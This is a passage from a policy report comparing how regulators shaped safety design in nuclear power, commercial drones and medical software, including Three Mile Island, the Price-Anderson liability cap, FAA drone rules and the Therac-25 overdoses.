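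On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The control panel did not show this clearly. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted, and about 144,000 people left the area.

The AEC and the industry had assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of such an accident, and had given much less thought to small faults that operators might make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed them on.

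The NRC then tightened operator training and licensing, worked with the industry on simulators and control rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and set up an office to study operating data. It also required evacuation plans for everyone within 10 miles of a plant. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to evaluate plants and spread good practice. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, treats this sort of collaboration as the industry's main response to the accident. These measures did not require a new reactor design.

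Regulators sometimes knew about a hazard and did not act. In the mid-1960s they worried that the system for shutting a reactor down quickly might fail when it was needed. Lochbaum's *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (2018), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, reports that the industry resisted and that the two sides spent the 1970s exchanging studies. The regulator had the legal power to act throughout, but adopted a rule only after the system had failed three times in June 1980 and twice in February 1983.

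### Does the cap make owners less careful?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests the scheme as a model for frontier AI. The cap is the scheme's most disputed part. The economist Anthony Heyes argued in Regulation (2002) that it makes a profit-seeking owner less careful. The effect is the same when a firm cannot pay in full. Heyes and Liston-Heyes add in *Capping Environmental Liability* that once the damage passes the cap, liability gives the owner no reason to stop the accident from getting worse.

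Damage could exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected worst-case estimates from owners' licence renewal applications, ranging from $6 billion to $57 billion in costs outside the plant. They put damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion.

The pool weakens the incentive further. Above the first $500 million, the owner of a single reactor pays one ninety-fifth of the damage, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another owner's. A precaution that prevented $10 of public damage in this layer would save the owner about 10 cents.

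Defenders see the same feature as an advantage because it gives every owner a stake in every other owner's safety. Neutron Economy (2013), a pro-nuclear blog, credits the scheme with the industry's habit of sharing technical information. That is plausible, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island seems to have done more than the pool to encourage this sharing. Congress created the pool in 1975, and four years later the warnings that might have helped at Three Mile Island still had not circulated.

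Insurers also inspect the plants they cover and can charge more for a bad one. But the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Even doubling it would be a mild penalty compared with losing a licence.

That leaves licensing as the main substitute for liability. Heyes accepts that regulators can stop owners from skimping on safety but doubts that they always will. He cites a Canadian court case over a similar liability cap, in which the economist Ralph Winter testified about an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro. Winter said the memo showed that the utility weighed the cost of extra safety and used its own discretion even under regulation. He was sure that the cap raised the risk of an accident but could not say by how much.

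The cap looks less harmful for two other reasons. First, an owner whose reactor melts down loses the reactor. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, while the public's claims and legal expenses came to $71 million. Second, *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, on Atomic Insights, another pro-nuclear blog, quotes the economist Geoffrey Rothwell's argument that victims would get less without a cap because the owner would go bankrupt. The cap can reduce care only among owners who could afford to pay more than it requires.

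Economists have tried to put a price on the protection. If *q* is the damage from an accident and *L* is the cap, the subsidy is roughly the expected damage above the cap,

E[max(*q* − *L*, 0)],

plus whatever an insurer would charge for handling the risk. Since there are hardly any large accidents to count, Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a curve to two pieces of information: the premium for the first $160 million of cover, and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

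In a published comment, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed that this calculation misread the insurance contracts and was between four and ten times too high. Their corrected figures were $13.3 million and $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 study, used accident models instead and estimated about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a new plant's electricity. The office warned against treating this estimate as precise. It describes a $500 billion accident happening three times in 100 million years, which works out at only $15,000 a year, so either the $600,000 includes other accidents or one of the figures is wrong.

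Heyes later called both his estimate and the one he had corrected unreliable at best. Both estimates depend on insurers knowing the true odds of a catastrophe, and he pointed out that they don't. His own guess was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, even the bottom of that range comes to nearly $40 million a year, many times his published figure.

It would be unwise to rely on these numbers as evidence of more than the subsidy's existence. They also measure what the cap is worth to owners, not how much less careful it makes them. Heyes found little or no hard evidence on the cap's effect on care.

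### How much the law explains

Fear of an accident might have led engineers to build containment and backup cooling even without an early licensing law. People had known since Hiroshima what radiation could do, and the industry's supporters believed that one bad accident could set it back by years or destroy it.

But the plants also heated rivers and lakes, which could harm fish, and the early law did not cover this hazard. The AEC said it had authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. Utilities knew how to build cooling towers and ponds but resisted the expense. Protests, lawsuits and delays followed, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters included cooling systems. Congress eventually gave the AEC authority over the problem, but Walker and Wellock think the utilities' own calculations mattered more.

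So the same companies, working on the same plants, designed for radiation from the start but for hot water only after ignoring it became expensive. This is what we would expect if requiring permission before construction changes the first design. The comparison is far from a clean test, though, because warm water is much less frightening than a meltdown.

The Soviet state controlled its reactors from the beginning and knew the dangers of radiation as well as anyone, yet the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building. This makes it harder to credit containment to fear alone, and it shows that early state authority did not guarantee containment either. In the American system, by contrast, outside experts reviewed each design, at least after 1957, and the public could read their findings.

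The timing probably mattered most for the parts of a plant that are hard to add later. The NRC could require operators to be retrained after Three Mile Island, but it could hardly have had a containment building put around every reactor in the country. Three Mile Island already had one, and it held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped.

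## Commercial drones: an aviation regulator already in charge

The FAA's authority over drones rests on a definition that predates their commercial use. In the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, Congress defined an aircraft as any contrivance "now known or hereafter invented" for flight. The definition mattered again in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), a decision by the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties.

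For a long time the FAA hardly used its authority over small uncrewed aircraft. In 1981 it published voluntary standards that asked hobbyists to keep model aircraft below 400 feet and away from populated areas. In 2007 it announced that businesses could not rely on those standards and needed its specific approval to fly. The FAA usually offered an experimental certificate, which did not cover paid work, so the requirement amounted to a ban for most companies.

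Large-scale commercial deployment began only after August 2016, when the FAA's general rule for small drones took effect. By then jurisdiction was fairly clear, but detailed standards were not, and Congress had never written special rules on who pays for harm caused by drones.

### Is a drone an aircraft?

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small remotely controlled aircraft around the University of Virginia to shoot video for a client. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with vehicles inside, took it as high as 1,500 feet, and steered it straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. It fined him $10,000 for careless or reckless flying.

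Pirker replied that aviation regulations did not cover model aircraft, and that the FAA's 1981 and 2007 documents were not binding. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the FAA answered that the ban on careless flying applied to every aircraft, even if the documents were not binding. In March 2014 a judge agreed with Pirker, writing that the FAA's reading could subject someone who threw a paper aeroplane to federal flight rules.

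The full board reversed that ruling in November. It read the definition literally and held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, large or small, with or without a person aboard. Pirker later settled for $1,100 without admitting fault.

The NTSB decided only that the ban on careless flying covered drones. It did not decide whether the FAA could use a policy notice to stop businesses from flying them. For eight months of 2014, a company's lawyers had good reason to doubt that even the ban on careless flying applied to drones.

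### From a near-ban to a general rule

Congress had meanwhile lost patience, and in February 2012 it told the FAA to integrate civilian drones into the national airspace by September 2015. It also let the agency exempt low-risk operations before a general rule was ready. Film companies received the first exemptions in September 2014. The FAA eventually granted more than 5,000, usually requiring the drone's pilot to hold a licence for crewed aircraft.

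Part 107, the general rule, replaced most of this. The FAA finalised it in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds and amended it in 2021 to allow some flights over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. A commercial operator must pass a written test, stay below 400 feet, keep the drone in sight and give way to every other aircraft. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) reports that nearly half a million people have qualified.

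Part 107 does not require design approval for drones used on ordinary flights. An estate agent can photograph a roof with the same model that a teenager flies in the park. Any comparison between hobby and commercial drones has to account for this overlap, because much of the commercial fleet consists of consumer products. Only operators who wanted to do something the general rule prohibits had to show the FAA additional engineering.

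### Towns, landowners and the cost of a crash

Part 107 left open how far federal law displaces state and local law, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Local Drone Regulation and Federal Preemption* (2017) notes. Newton, Massachusetts, tested that question in December 2016 by requiring owners to register their drones with the city and banning flights beyond the operator's sight. It also banned flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission, and required permission to fly over public property at any height.

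Michael Singer, a doctor and certified drone pilot who lived in Newton, sued the city. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so a local ban on flying below that height left him almost nowhere to fly. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down four provisions and said the city could redraft them. Newton appealed but then dropped the appeal, according to Rupprecht Law.

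The judge found that these provisions conflicted with federal law. The Daily Journal's *Local drone law preempted in first of its kind ruling* notes that he did not find that federal law bars towns from regulating drones at all, or say how close to the ground federal airspace begins. A city therefore cannot run its own aviation regime, but it may still be able to restrict take-offs from its parks or punish people who spy through windows.

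The states' general accident law continued to govern liability for drone accidents. Congress limited suits over ageing small planes in 1994 but set no comparable limit for drones, and Part 107 does not require operators to carry insurance.

Courts have had to apply old legal doctrines to drones. After a Kentucky homeowner shot down a drone over his property in 2015, the drone's owner asked a federal court to declare that it had been in federal airspace and to award him $1,500. The court dismissed the case in 2017 because it belonged under state law, without deciding whether a low-flying drone trespasses.

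There is little sign that this uncertainty changed designs. Most drones are light and most crashes cost little, so a maker probably had more to lose from a refused permit, or from press coverage of its drone hitting a jet engine, than from a typical crash.

### Hobby drones and the invisible fence

The 2012 Act also barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft flown purely for recreation, if the flyers followed a community organisation's safety guidelines and met a few other conditions. The FAA kept the power to act against people who endangered other aircraft. When Congress passed the exemption, most model aircraft belonged to club members who had built them.

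The first DJI Phantom, a ready-to-fly camera drone from the Chinese company that came to dominate the market, went on sale a year later. By 2015 the electronics industry expected Americans to buy about 700,000 drones in a year. The FAA began requiring owners to register in December 2015, but an appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017 because of the exemption. Congress restored registration that December and repealed the exemption in 2018. Recreational drones therefore reached mass sales while the exemption still partly limited the FAA's authority over them.

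These drones had some safety features. Many could return to their starting point after losing the control signal, and later models could sense obstacles. Customers would pay for both because a lost or broken drone cost them hundreds of dollars.

Geofencing mostly protects people other than the drone's user. The drone compares its position, determined by satellite, with a map of restricted areas and will not take off in them or fly into them. DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when no American rule required it. Within days of a man accidentally crashing a DJI Phantom on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company announced an update that would block flights over central Washington.

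DJI may have added geofencing to head off regulation or bad publicity, or simply because it thought it was a good idea. Whatever its reason for adding a voluntary safeguard, a company can withdraw it at any time. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of the American blocks with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It said that the FAA had never required geofencing, that operators were responsible for where they flew, and that the authorities now had other tools for finding offenders. Police and fire crews had also complained about having to unlock drones during emergencies.

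Four days before that announcement, a small drone struck a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put a hole in its wing. DJI's change cannot have caused the collision, which shows that the older arrangement did not prevent every collision either. In 2017 a hobbyist's Phantom hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island. The hobbyist had flown it miles out of sight, did not know about a temporary flight restriction, and told investigators that he relied on DJI's app to warn him.

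The main tool DJI had in mind was Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position and its operator's location by radio. The FAA issued the rule in January 2021, years after the boom in sales. Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into new drones, while owners of many older ones had to retrofit a separate module. For some popular models, the retrofit was only a software update from DJI.

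Remote ID does little to prevent collisions. The FAA designed it to help police find drone operators, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. One research group told GAO that some beacons can be detected from far enough away for a crewed aircraft to avoid the drone, while others that also meet the FAA's standard can be detected at only a fraction of that range.

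### What operators built to get permission

A company that wants to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft without a person watching the sky. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights under Part 107, and GAO examined which technologies the applicants used.

Most relied on ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position at least once a second. A drone with a receiver can pick up the signal of a plane a few miles away and move out of the way. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to broadcast in much of the low airspace where drones fly, and some military and police aircraft can switch their signal off.

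To detect those, an operator needs something else:

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Long range; gives position and speed | Misses aircraft that are not broadcasting; hills block the signal |
| Cameras | Can look in every direction | Confuse birds with aircraft; affected by cloud |
| Microphones | Can recognise types of aircraft by propeller sound | Pick up wind and traffic; add weight |
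| Ground radar | Works day and night | Can have a short range; hard to move |

Two independent methods also protect against a common-mode failure like the cable fire at Browns Ferry. If somebody jams GPS, position broadcasts from every aircraft nearby may disappear or become wrong, but a microphone still works. One company that GAO visited had won approval for a drone that combines ADS-B with microphones and steers itself away from danger. Zipline, a delivery company that GAO interviewed, has publicly described a system like this.

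The extra equipment also adds a risk. A drone operator told GAO that heavier sensors would make a drone more dangerous if it hit an aircraft. The argument is self-interested, but it is correct that a heavier drone hits with more energy at the same speed.

Delivery companies also designed their drones to cope with failures. Wing's aircraft has a dozen small propellers for hovering, so it can lose one without crashing. Zipline's original fixed-wing aircraft has backup propulsion and a parachute.

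The energy of a fall explains the parachute. Ignoring air resistance, a 2-pound drone that falls 100 feet hits the ground with 200 foot-pounds of energy. For one category of flights over people, Part 107 limits injury to what 11 foot-pounds from a rigid object would cause. If the drone transferred all its energy to a person, it would have to hit no faster than if it had fallen about 5.5 feet. A flexible drone transfers less, but many would still need a parachute or a much lighter frame.

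For these flights, the maker must prove this by a method the FAA accepts and then declare that its product complies, according to an FAA notice. Parachute companies wrote some of these methods. The Department of Transportation has published the FAA's acceptance of one from AVSS and, in 2026, one from ParaZero. This is good evidence that a rule created demand for a specific safety device, since hobbyists buy few parachutes.

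A company must then prove that its drones are reliable. If a drone loses control with probability p in each flight hour, the chance of flying n hours without losing control is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control. For 1 in 10,000 it needs about 30,000 hours, which would take ten drones, each flying eight hours a day, just over a year. When Zipline applied in the United States, it could draw on years of deliveries in Rwanda and Ghana.

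Operators also accept limits on their flights. One FAA waiver (2026) allows flights over people and moving vehicles without keeping the drone continuously in sight, but not at night or in twilight, and only if the drone has built-in Remote ID.

All this fits the prediction that firms gather more safety evidence before launch when permission depends on it. Still, the comparison with hobby drones exaggerates the law's effect. Delivery drones fly over strangers all day, and their owners are well-known companies that expect to keep flying for years, so these companies would have wanted reliable aircraft anyway. The strongest evidence for the law's influence is in details that closely follow the approval criteria, such as a parachute sized to an injury limit.

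These systems also still had gaps after regulators permitted them to fly. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into a crane in Arizona. Equipment for avoiding planes does not necessarily help a drone avoid a recently raised crane boom.

### Europe's risk score

European regulators ask similar questions in a more standard form. Since the end of 2020, operators in the European Union have been able to fly low-risk drones without prior approval. For riskier flights that don't need full aircraft certification, most operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities.

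The operator first describes the flight's aircraft, route, crew and procedures. It then scores the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Safeguards that reduce harm, such as a parachute, lower the score if the operator can show that they work.

Next it grades the risk of meeting another aircraft from "a", for airspace with almost no other traffic, to "d", for areas such as those around a major airport. The operator can lower the grade by choosing a quieter route or time. The resulting grade determines how well the drone must detect other aircraft.

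A table combines the ground score and the air grade into an assurance level from I to VI. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet safety objectives for design, maintenance, training and procedures, and how much outside checking the operator needs. The operator also has to show that a drone that goes astray won't reach a more dangerous area nearby. All the evidence goes to the authority in one file, much like a safety case.

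Suppose a company wants to deliver medicine with a drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres a second. It could fly either of two routes, both in uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet.

| | Farmland, fewer than 50 people per sq km | Suburb, fewer than 5,000 people per sq km |
|---|---|---|
| Ground score at the start | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction for a tested parachute | 1 | 1 |
| Final ground score | 3 | 5 |
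| Air grade | b | c |
| Share of nearby aircraft the drone must detect | About half | About 90 per cent |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Tolerable rate of losing control | 1 in 100 flight hours | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

Without the parachute, the suburban route would score 6 for ground risk and need level V. At level IV the European Union Aviation Safety Agency verifies the design, but at level V the aircraft needs a full type certificate, as an airliner does. The parachute could therefore save the company a long and expensive certification. An engineer can work this out before designing the aircraft, as a clear early standard should allow.

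The score is less precise than it looks. If the suburb had 5,100 people per square kilometre instead of 4,900, the starting ground score would rise to 7 and the parachute would no longer keep the flight at level IV, although the danger would barely have changed. Sharp thresholds also give operators a reason to draw their routes around a census boundary. The scoring system may still be better than the American waiver process, which has given applicants no comparable table to design against.

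### What Part 108 would require

The FAA has proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. It would replace individual waivers with two kinds of authorisation, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Smaller, lower-risk operators would get a permit, which the agency could issue quickly. Operators with larger fleets, or with heavier or faster aircraft, would need a certificate, which requires a training programme and a formal safety management system. The rule would sort places into five categories by population density, and only certificate holders could fly over the two densest, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

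Drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, could fly without a traditional airworthiness certificate. Industry bodies would write technical standards, and manufacturers would test their aircraft against them and keep the results. The FAA would decide whether to accept an aircraft's airworthiness on that basis. Operators would need approval for the area where they fly, a plan for lost communications, and a data service, their own or a contractor's, to keep drones apart. Operators would have to report losses of control, failures of the data service, and any flight that causes more than $500 of damage.

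The most disputed part of the proposal is the right of way. Drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. The proposal would give them priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions listed in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026): when the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, when it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, when the two meet in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and when they meet over the most densely populated areas.

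This would change what engineers have to build. Drones would need to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position only in the busier airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere an ADS-B receiver would be enough, and a company could leave out the microphones and cameras that some waiver holders installed. Yet transport officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to avoid other aircraft.

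The duty to give way would shift to pilots who may not be able to do so. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) argued that many of the provisions severely endanger crewed aircraft at low altitude, where crop dusters work. Hang-glider pilots told the FAA in 2022 that they could not give way to drones, which are small, fast and hard to see. More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right of way.

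Supporters answer that a pilot can keep priority by broadcasting. The FAA has considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to do so but held back because of the cost. It would instead define a cheap portable device. The agency had earlier written a standard for a voluntary beacon for gliders and similar aircraft, but by the time of GAO's review nobody had manufactured it, partly because it was expensive to develop. In 2024 tests of portable transmitters, the signal weakened depending on where the device sat in the cockpit, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built. The prospect of losing priority would at least give pilots a reason to buy a portable device.

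Others raised opposite objections. Some commenters told the FAA that equipment for detecting silent aircraft would be prohibitively expensive and that its benefits were unproven. At meetings in January 2026, some drone makers and industry groups asked for performance requirements that do not name a technology, because designs are changing quickly. Owens made a similar argument about cars.

The rule has been slow to arrive. The FAA began work on it in 2021, missed a September 2024 deadline for the proposal and published it in August 2025. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period to ask about the right of way and portable devices, and it then missed a presidential deadline of February for the final version. White House officials received the final text on 10 July and, as Ryan reports, were still reviewing it on 3 December, days before the statutory deadline.

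### Delay and the safety record

The industry complains that this waiting grounded useful flights. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI, the trade association for uncrewed vehicles, called the existing system a patchwork that has limited operators' growth. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects Part 108 to help emergency services, infrastructure inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety design right.

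In March 2015 Amazon told the Senate that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that the model was already obsolete, and that the company was testing newer ones abroad. Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, but the FAA did not let it fly American deliveries out of sight without ground observers until September 2023. The FAA had a harder problem because the United States has far more small planes than Rwanda, but that may not explain the whole gap of nearly seven years.

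Supporters of caution, however, can point to the small number of serious accidents. The FAA forecast that by the end of 2025 Americans would have more than 1 million commercial drones and about 1.9 million recreational ones. Yet GAO reports that the NTSB investigated only 37 domestic drone incidents between 2006 and October 2024 and attributed five of them to a collision with a crewed aircraft.

Those counts omit incidents the board did not investigate and the Los Angeles collision, which came later. Near misses are much more common but harder to verify. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, though some of the objects are probably birds or balloons. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) describes unauthorised flights near airports as a danger to other aircraft and a disruption to air traffic control.

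The low number of collisions is weak evidence that the waiver system worked. Most drones fly within sight of their operators and do not need a waiver, and flights near airports often involve people who ignored the rules or did not know them. A fair test would compare accidents per flight hour for operators with and without waivers, but the published counts do not include flight hours.

Blaming the delay on the FAA's early jurisdiction would also be wrong. FAA officials told GAO that waivers take so much work because there are no standards for detecting and avoiding aircraft, so staff must assess every application separately. They also said the agency had put its resources into waivers and Part 108, which left too few to plan how drones and crewed aircraft will eventually communicate.

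## Medical software: accidents first, then design rules

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976. Six years later, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, began selling the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. American hospitals installed five and Canadian hospitals six. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of the patients died as a result.

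The FDA clearly had jurisdiction over the Therac-25, but it had no rule for designing such a machine or its software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

### How the machine overdosed its patients

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target. A cone-shaped filter evened out the rays but absorbed much of their strength, so the beam current had to be about 100 times greater than for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. It also had a third position with a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off in that position. The basic danger of any such machine is that the high-current beam fires while the turntable is in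 the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this whatever the computer did. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from code for an older machine.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a coding error, the program detected corrections only at the start of that period. One part of the program used the correction and set the turntable for electrons, but another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads and may have received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose lower than prescribed, so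 the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. In April 1986 the same fault caused a fatal overdose in a second patient at the same hospital.

A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only if a stored number was not zero. On every pass during set-up, the program added one to this number, when it should have set it to a fixed value. The number was stored in one byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes, with the mirror still in the beam's path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

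A physicist in Chicago later found the Tyler fault in his hospital's Therac-20. It blew fuses there, mostly when new students were learning to use the machine, but hurt nobody. The same bug killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked the Therac-20's independent hardware protection.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. The company later told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even 2,700 hours without a dangerous failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures happen less often than about once every 900 hours.

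### What the FDA could and could not require

The Therac-25 reached American hospitals through premarket notification, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. The machine passed even though its maker, AECL, had moved safety functions from hardware to software.

The FDA also could do little about how AECL wrote that software. Its manufacturing rule, issued in 1978, covered how companies made, packed, stored and installed devices. Congress did not give the agency power to add rules on design until 1990, according to the FDA's *Quality System Regulation* (1996). Before then, inspectors could not judge the quality of a machine's specification, only whether the factory had followed it.

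The agency also relied on manufacturers to report accidents, because hospitals had no duty to report them until Congress changed the law in 1990. The first victim, in Georgia, sued AECL in November 1985, but nobody at the company investigated at the time. Four months later, AECL staff told the Tyler hospital's physicist, by his account, that they knew of no overdoses. AECL had received a warning through liability law before anyone died in Texas, but it had no procedure for following up.

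In November 1985, after an overdose in Ontario, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to redesign the machine to stop completely after a dosage fault, instead of letting operators press a key and continue. It also asked for an independent check on the turntable. AECL had made neither change when the Tyler accidents happened.

The FDA's powers were much stronger once a product had proved defective. AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to pull the cap off the "up" key and tape over the switch. The FDA rejected the letter because AECL had not explained the danger in it. In May 1986 the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a full correction plan. When officials asked for the software test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed.

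The correction plan went through five revisions, and the delay did harm. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes prompted by Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose nine months later, but nobody had yet installed them. After Yakima, the FDA had hospitals told to stop routine treatment with the machine until the repairs were ready. The final plan restored hardware safeguards, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. An FDA official had written that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail.

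Leveson and Turner call the agency's response impressive, given how little experience it had with such cases. They give users most of the credit for finding the problems and forcing AECL to act. Some hospitals had already added their own interlocks, one of which AECL had described as redundant.

### Rules for designing software

The FDA justified its design rules mainly with recall data. It reviewed recalls from 1983 to 1989 and traced about 44 per cent of the quality problems to the product's design. For software the figure was over 90 per cent, usually because the maker had not validated the program before production. The FDA published the rule in October 1996 and began full enforcement of the design requirements in June 1998, 22 years after it gained authority over devices.

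These requirements, called design controls, apply before production starts. The maker plans the work, writes down what the device must do, reviews the design as it develops, and verifies that the result meets the written requirements. It must then validate the device by showing that it meets its users' needs. The maker chooses the methods. Since February 2026 the FDA has used an international standard, ISO 13485, for most of these requirements, and it considers the standard substantially similar to its earlier rules.

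The FDA also stated that the 1996 rule does not preempt state liability suits. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks most state suits over a device's design. Because this approval is the strictest review and applies to the riskiest devices, patients who use those devices have the weakest legal claims if they are harmed.

Two further standards fill in the detail. IEC 62304, first published in 2006, covers the whole life of medical software, from planning to maintenance. It sorts software by the harm it could do, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains:

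| Class | Worst result of a software failure | What the maker must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or an acceptable risk | Requirements, system tests and release |
| B | An injury, but not a serious one | Also the architecture and more detailed verification |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also the detailed design |

ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole device, from identifying hazards to monitoring the controls, according to BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Trevino lists the controls in order of preference: inherently safe design, protective measures, and then warnings, instructions and training.

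Engineers applying this process to a machine like the Therac-25 would record the strong beam as a hazard, a misplaced turntable as the way it reaches a patient, and death as the possible harm. Under IEC 62304, they would have to assume that the software will fail when choosing its safety class, so they could not rely on an estimate of the odds of failure like AECL's 1 in 100 billion. If software were the only safeguard against the beam, it would belong in class C.

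The inherently safe design would be two machines, one for electrons and one for X-rays, but a hospital would have to buy both. A protective measure would be a switch that cuts power to the strong beam unless the target and filter are in place. Training and clear error messages come last, and AECL's letter about the "up" key belongs in this category.

The switch could also reduce the paperwork, because IEC 62304 allows controls outside the software to lower its class, but not a second routine in the same program. The standard thus gives makers a reason to install the kind of control that AECL removed. The Therac-25 itself might not benefit. Users reported that it sometimes gave 10 to 30 per cent too little radiation, and because an undertreated cancer can also kill, its software would probably stay in class C even with the switch.

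Next, the engineers would deliberately make the software command the wrong turntable position, confirm that the switch cuts the power, and record the result in the hazard's file. Reports from hospitals would go into the same file. If somebody later rewrote the turntable code, the team would have to review the analysis.

The Johner Institute thinks makers waste time arguing about classes and should develop all their software as if it were in class C. The standard's next edition, which the engineering company Critical Software expects in 2027, will have two levels instead of three.

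Older products have been a persistent problem. CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the European version of an amendment to IEC 62304, added requirements for software designed before the current standard existed. A company can reconstruct a risk file for a ten-year-old program, but too late to influence the original architecture.

### Updating a device without new approval

Software makers also keep changing products after release, which is risky. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributed 242 of 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242 (79 per cent), a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect.

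AI makes the problem harder because developers can improve a model by retraining it on new data, but retraining may also change its behaviour in unintended ways. A significant change to a device ordinarily needs a new submission to the FDA. Makers could avoid that expense by leaving an outdated model in place, which may not be safer.

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the risks. The maker can then release any version that follows the plan without seeking approval again. A change outside the plan, such as a new medical use, still needs its own review. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, describes the FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans as a move towards overseeing AI devices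 throughout their life cycle.

Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of strokes on brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it every year for new scanners. The plan could require the maker to test each new version on 400 stroke scans kept out of the training data, and to release it only if it finds at least 88 per cent of the strokes.

The fixed floor matters because, if the plan only required each version to come within two percentage points of the last one, five updates could take the program from 90 per cent to 80 without breaking any rule. The number of scans matters too. With the number used here, a version that really finds only 86 per cent of strokes would pass by luck about one time in seven.

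Engineers working under such a plan have to build the test set and choose the pass mark before they know how the new version performs, so they can't pick a test afterwards because the new version passes it. This effect of settling permission early would be visible in dated documents.

### How much evidence AI devices bring

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA says the list is not comprehensive. The FDA authorised 6 such devices in 2015 and 295 in 2025.

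Nearly all of them reached the market through premarket notification, the same route as the Therac-25. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that this route does not require makers to test a product prospectively on people. A maker can compare its product with an older one that also had little clinical evidence, so the gap in evidence can pass from one generation to the next.

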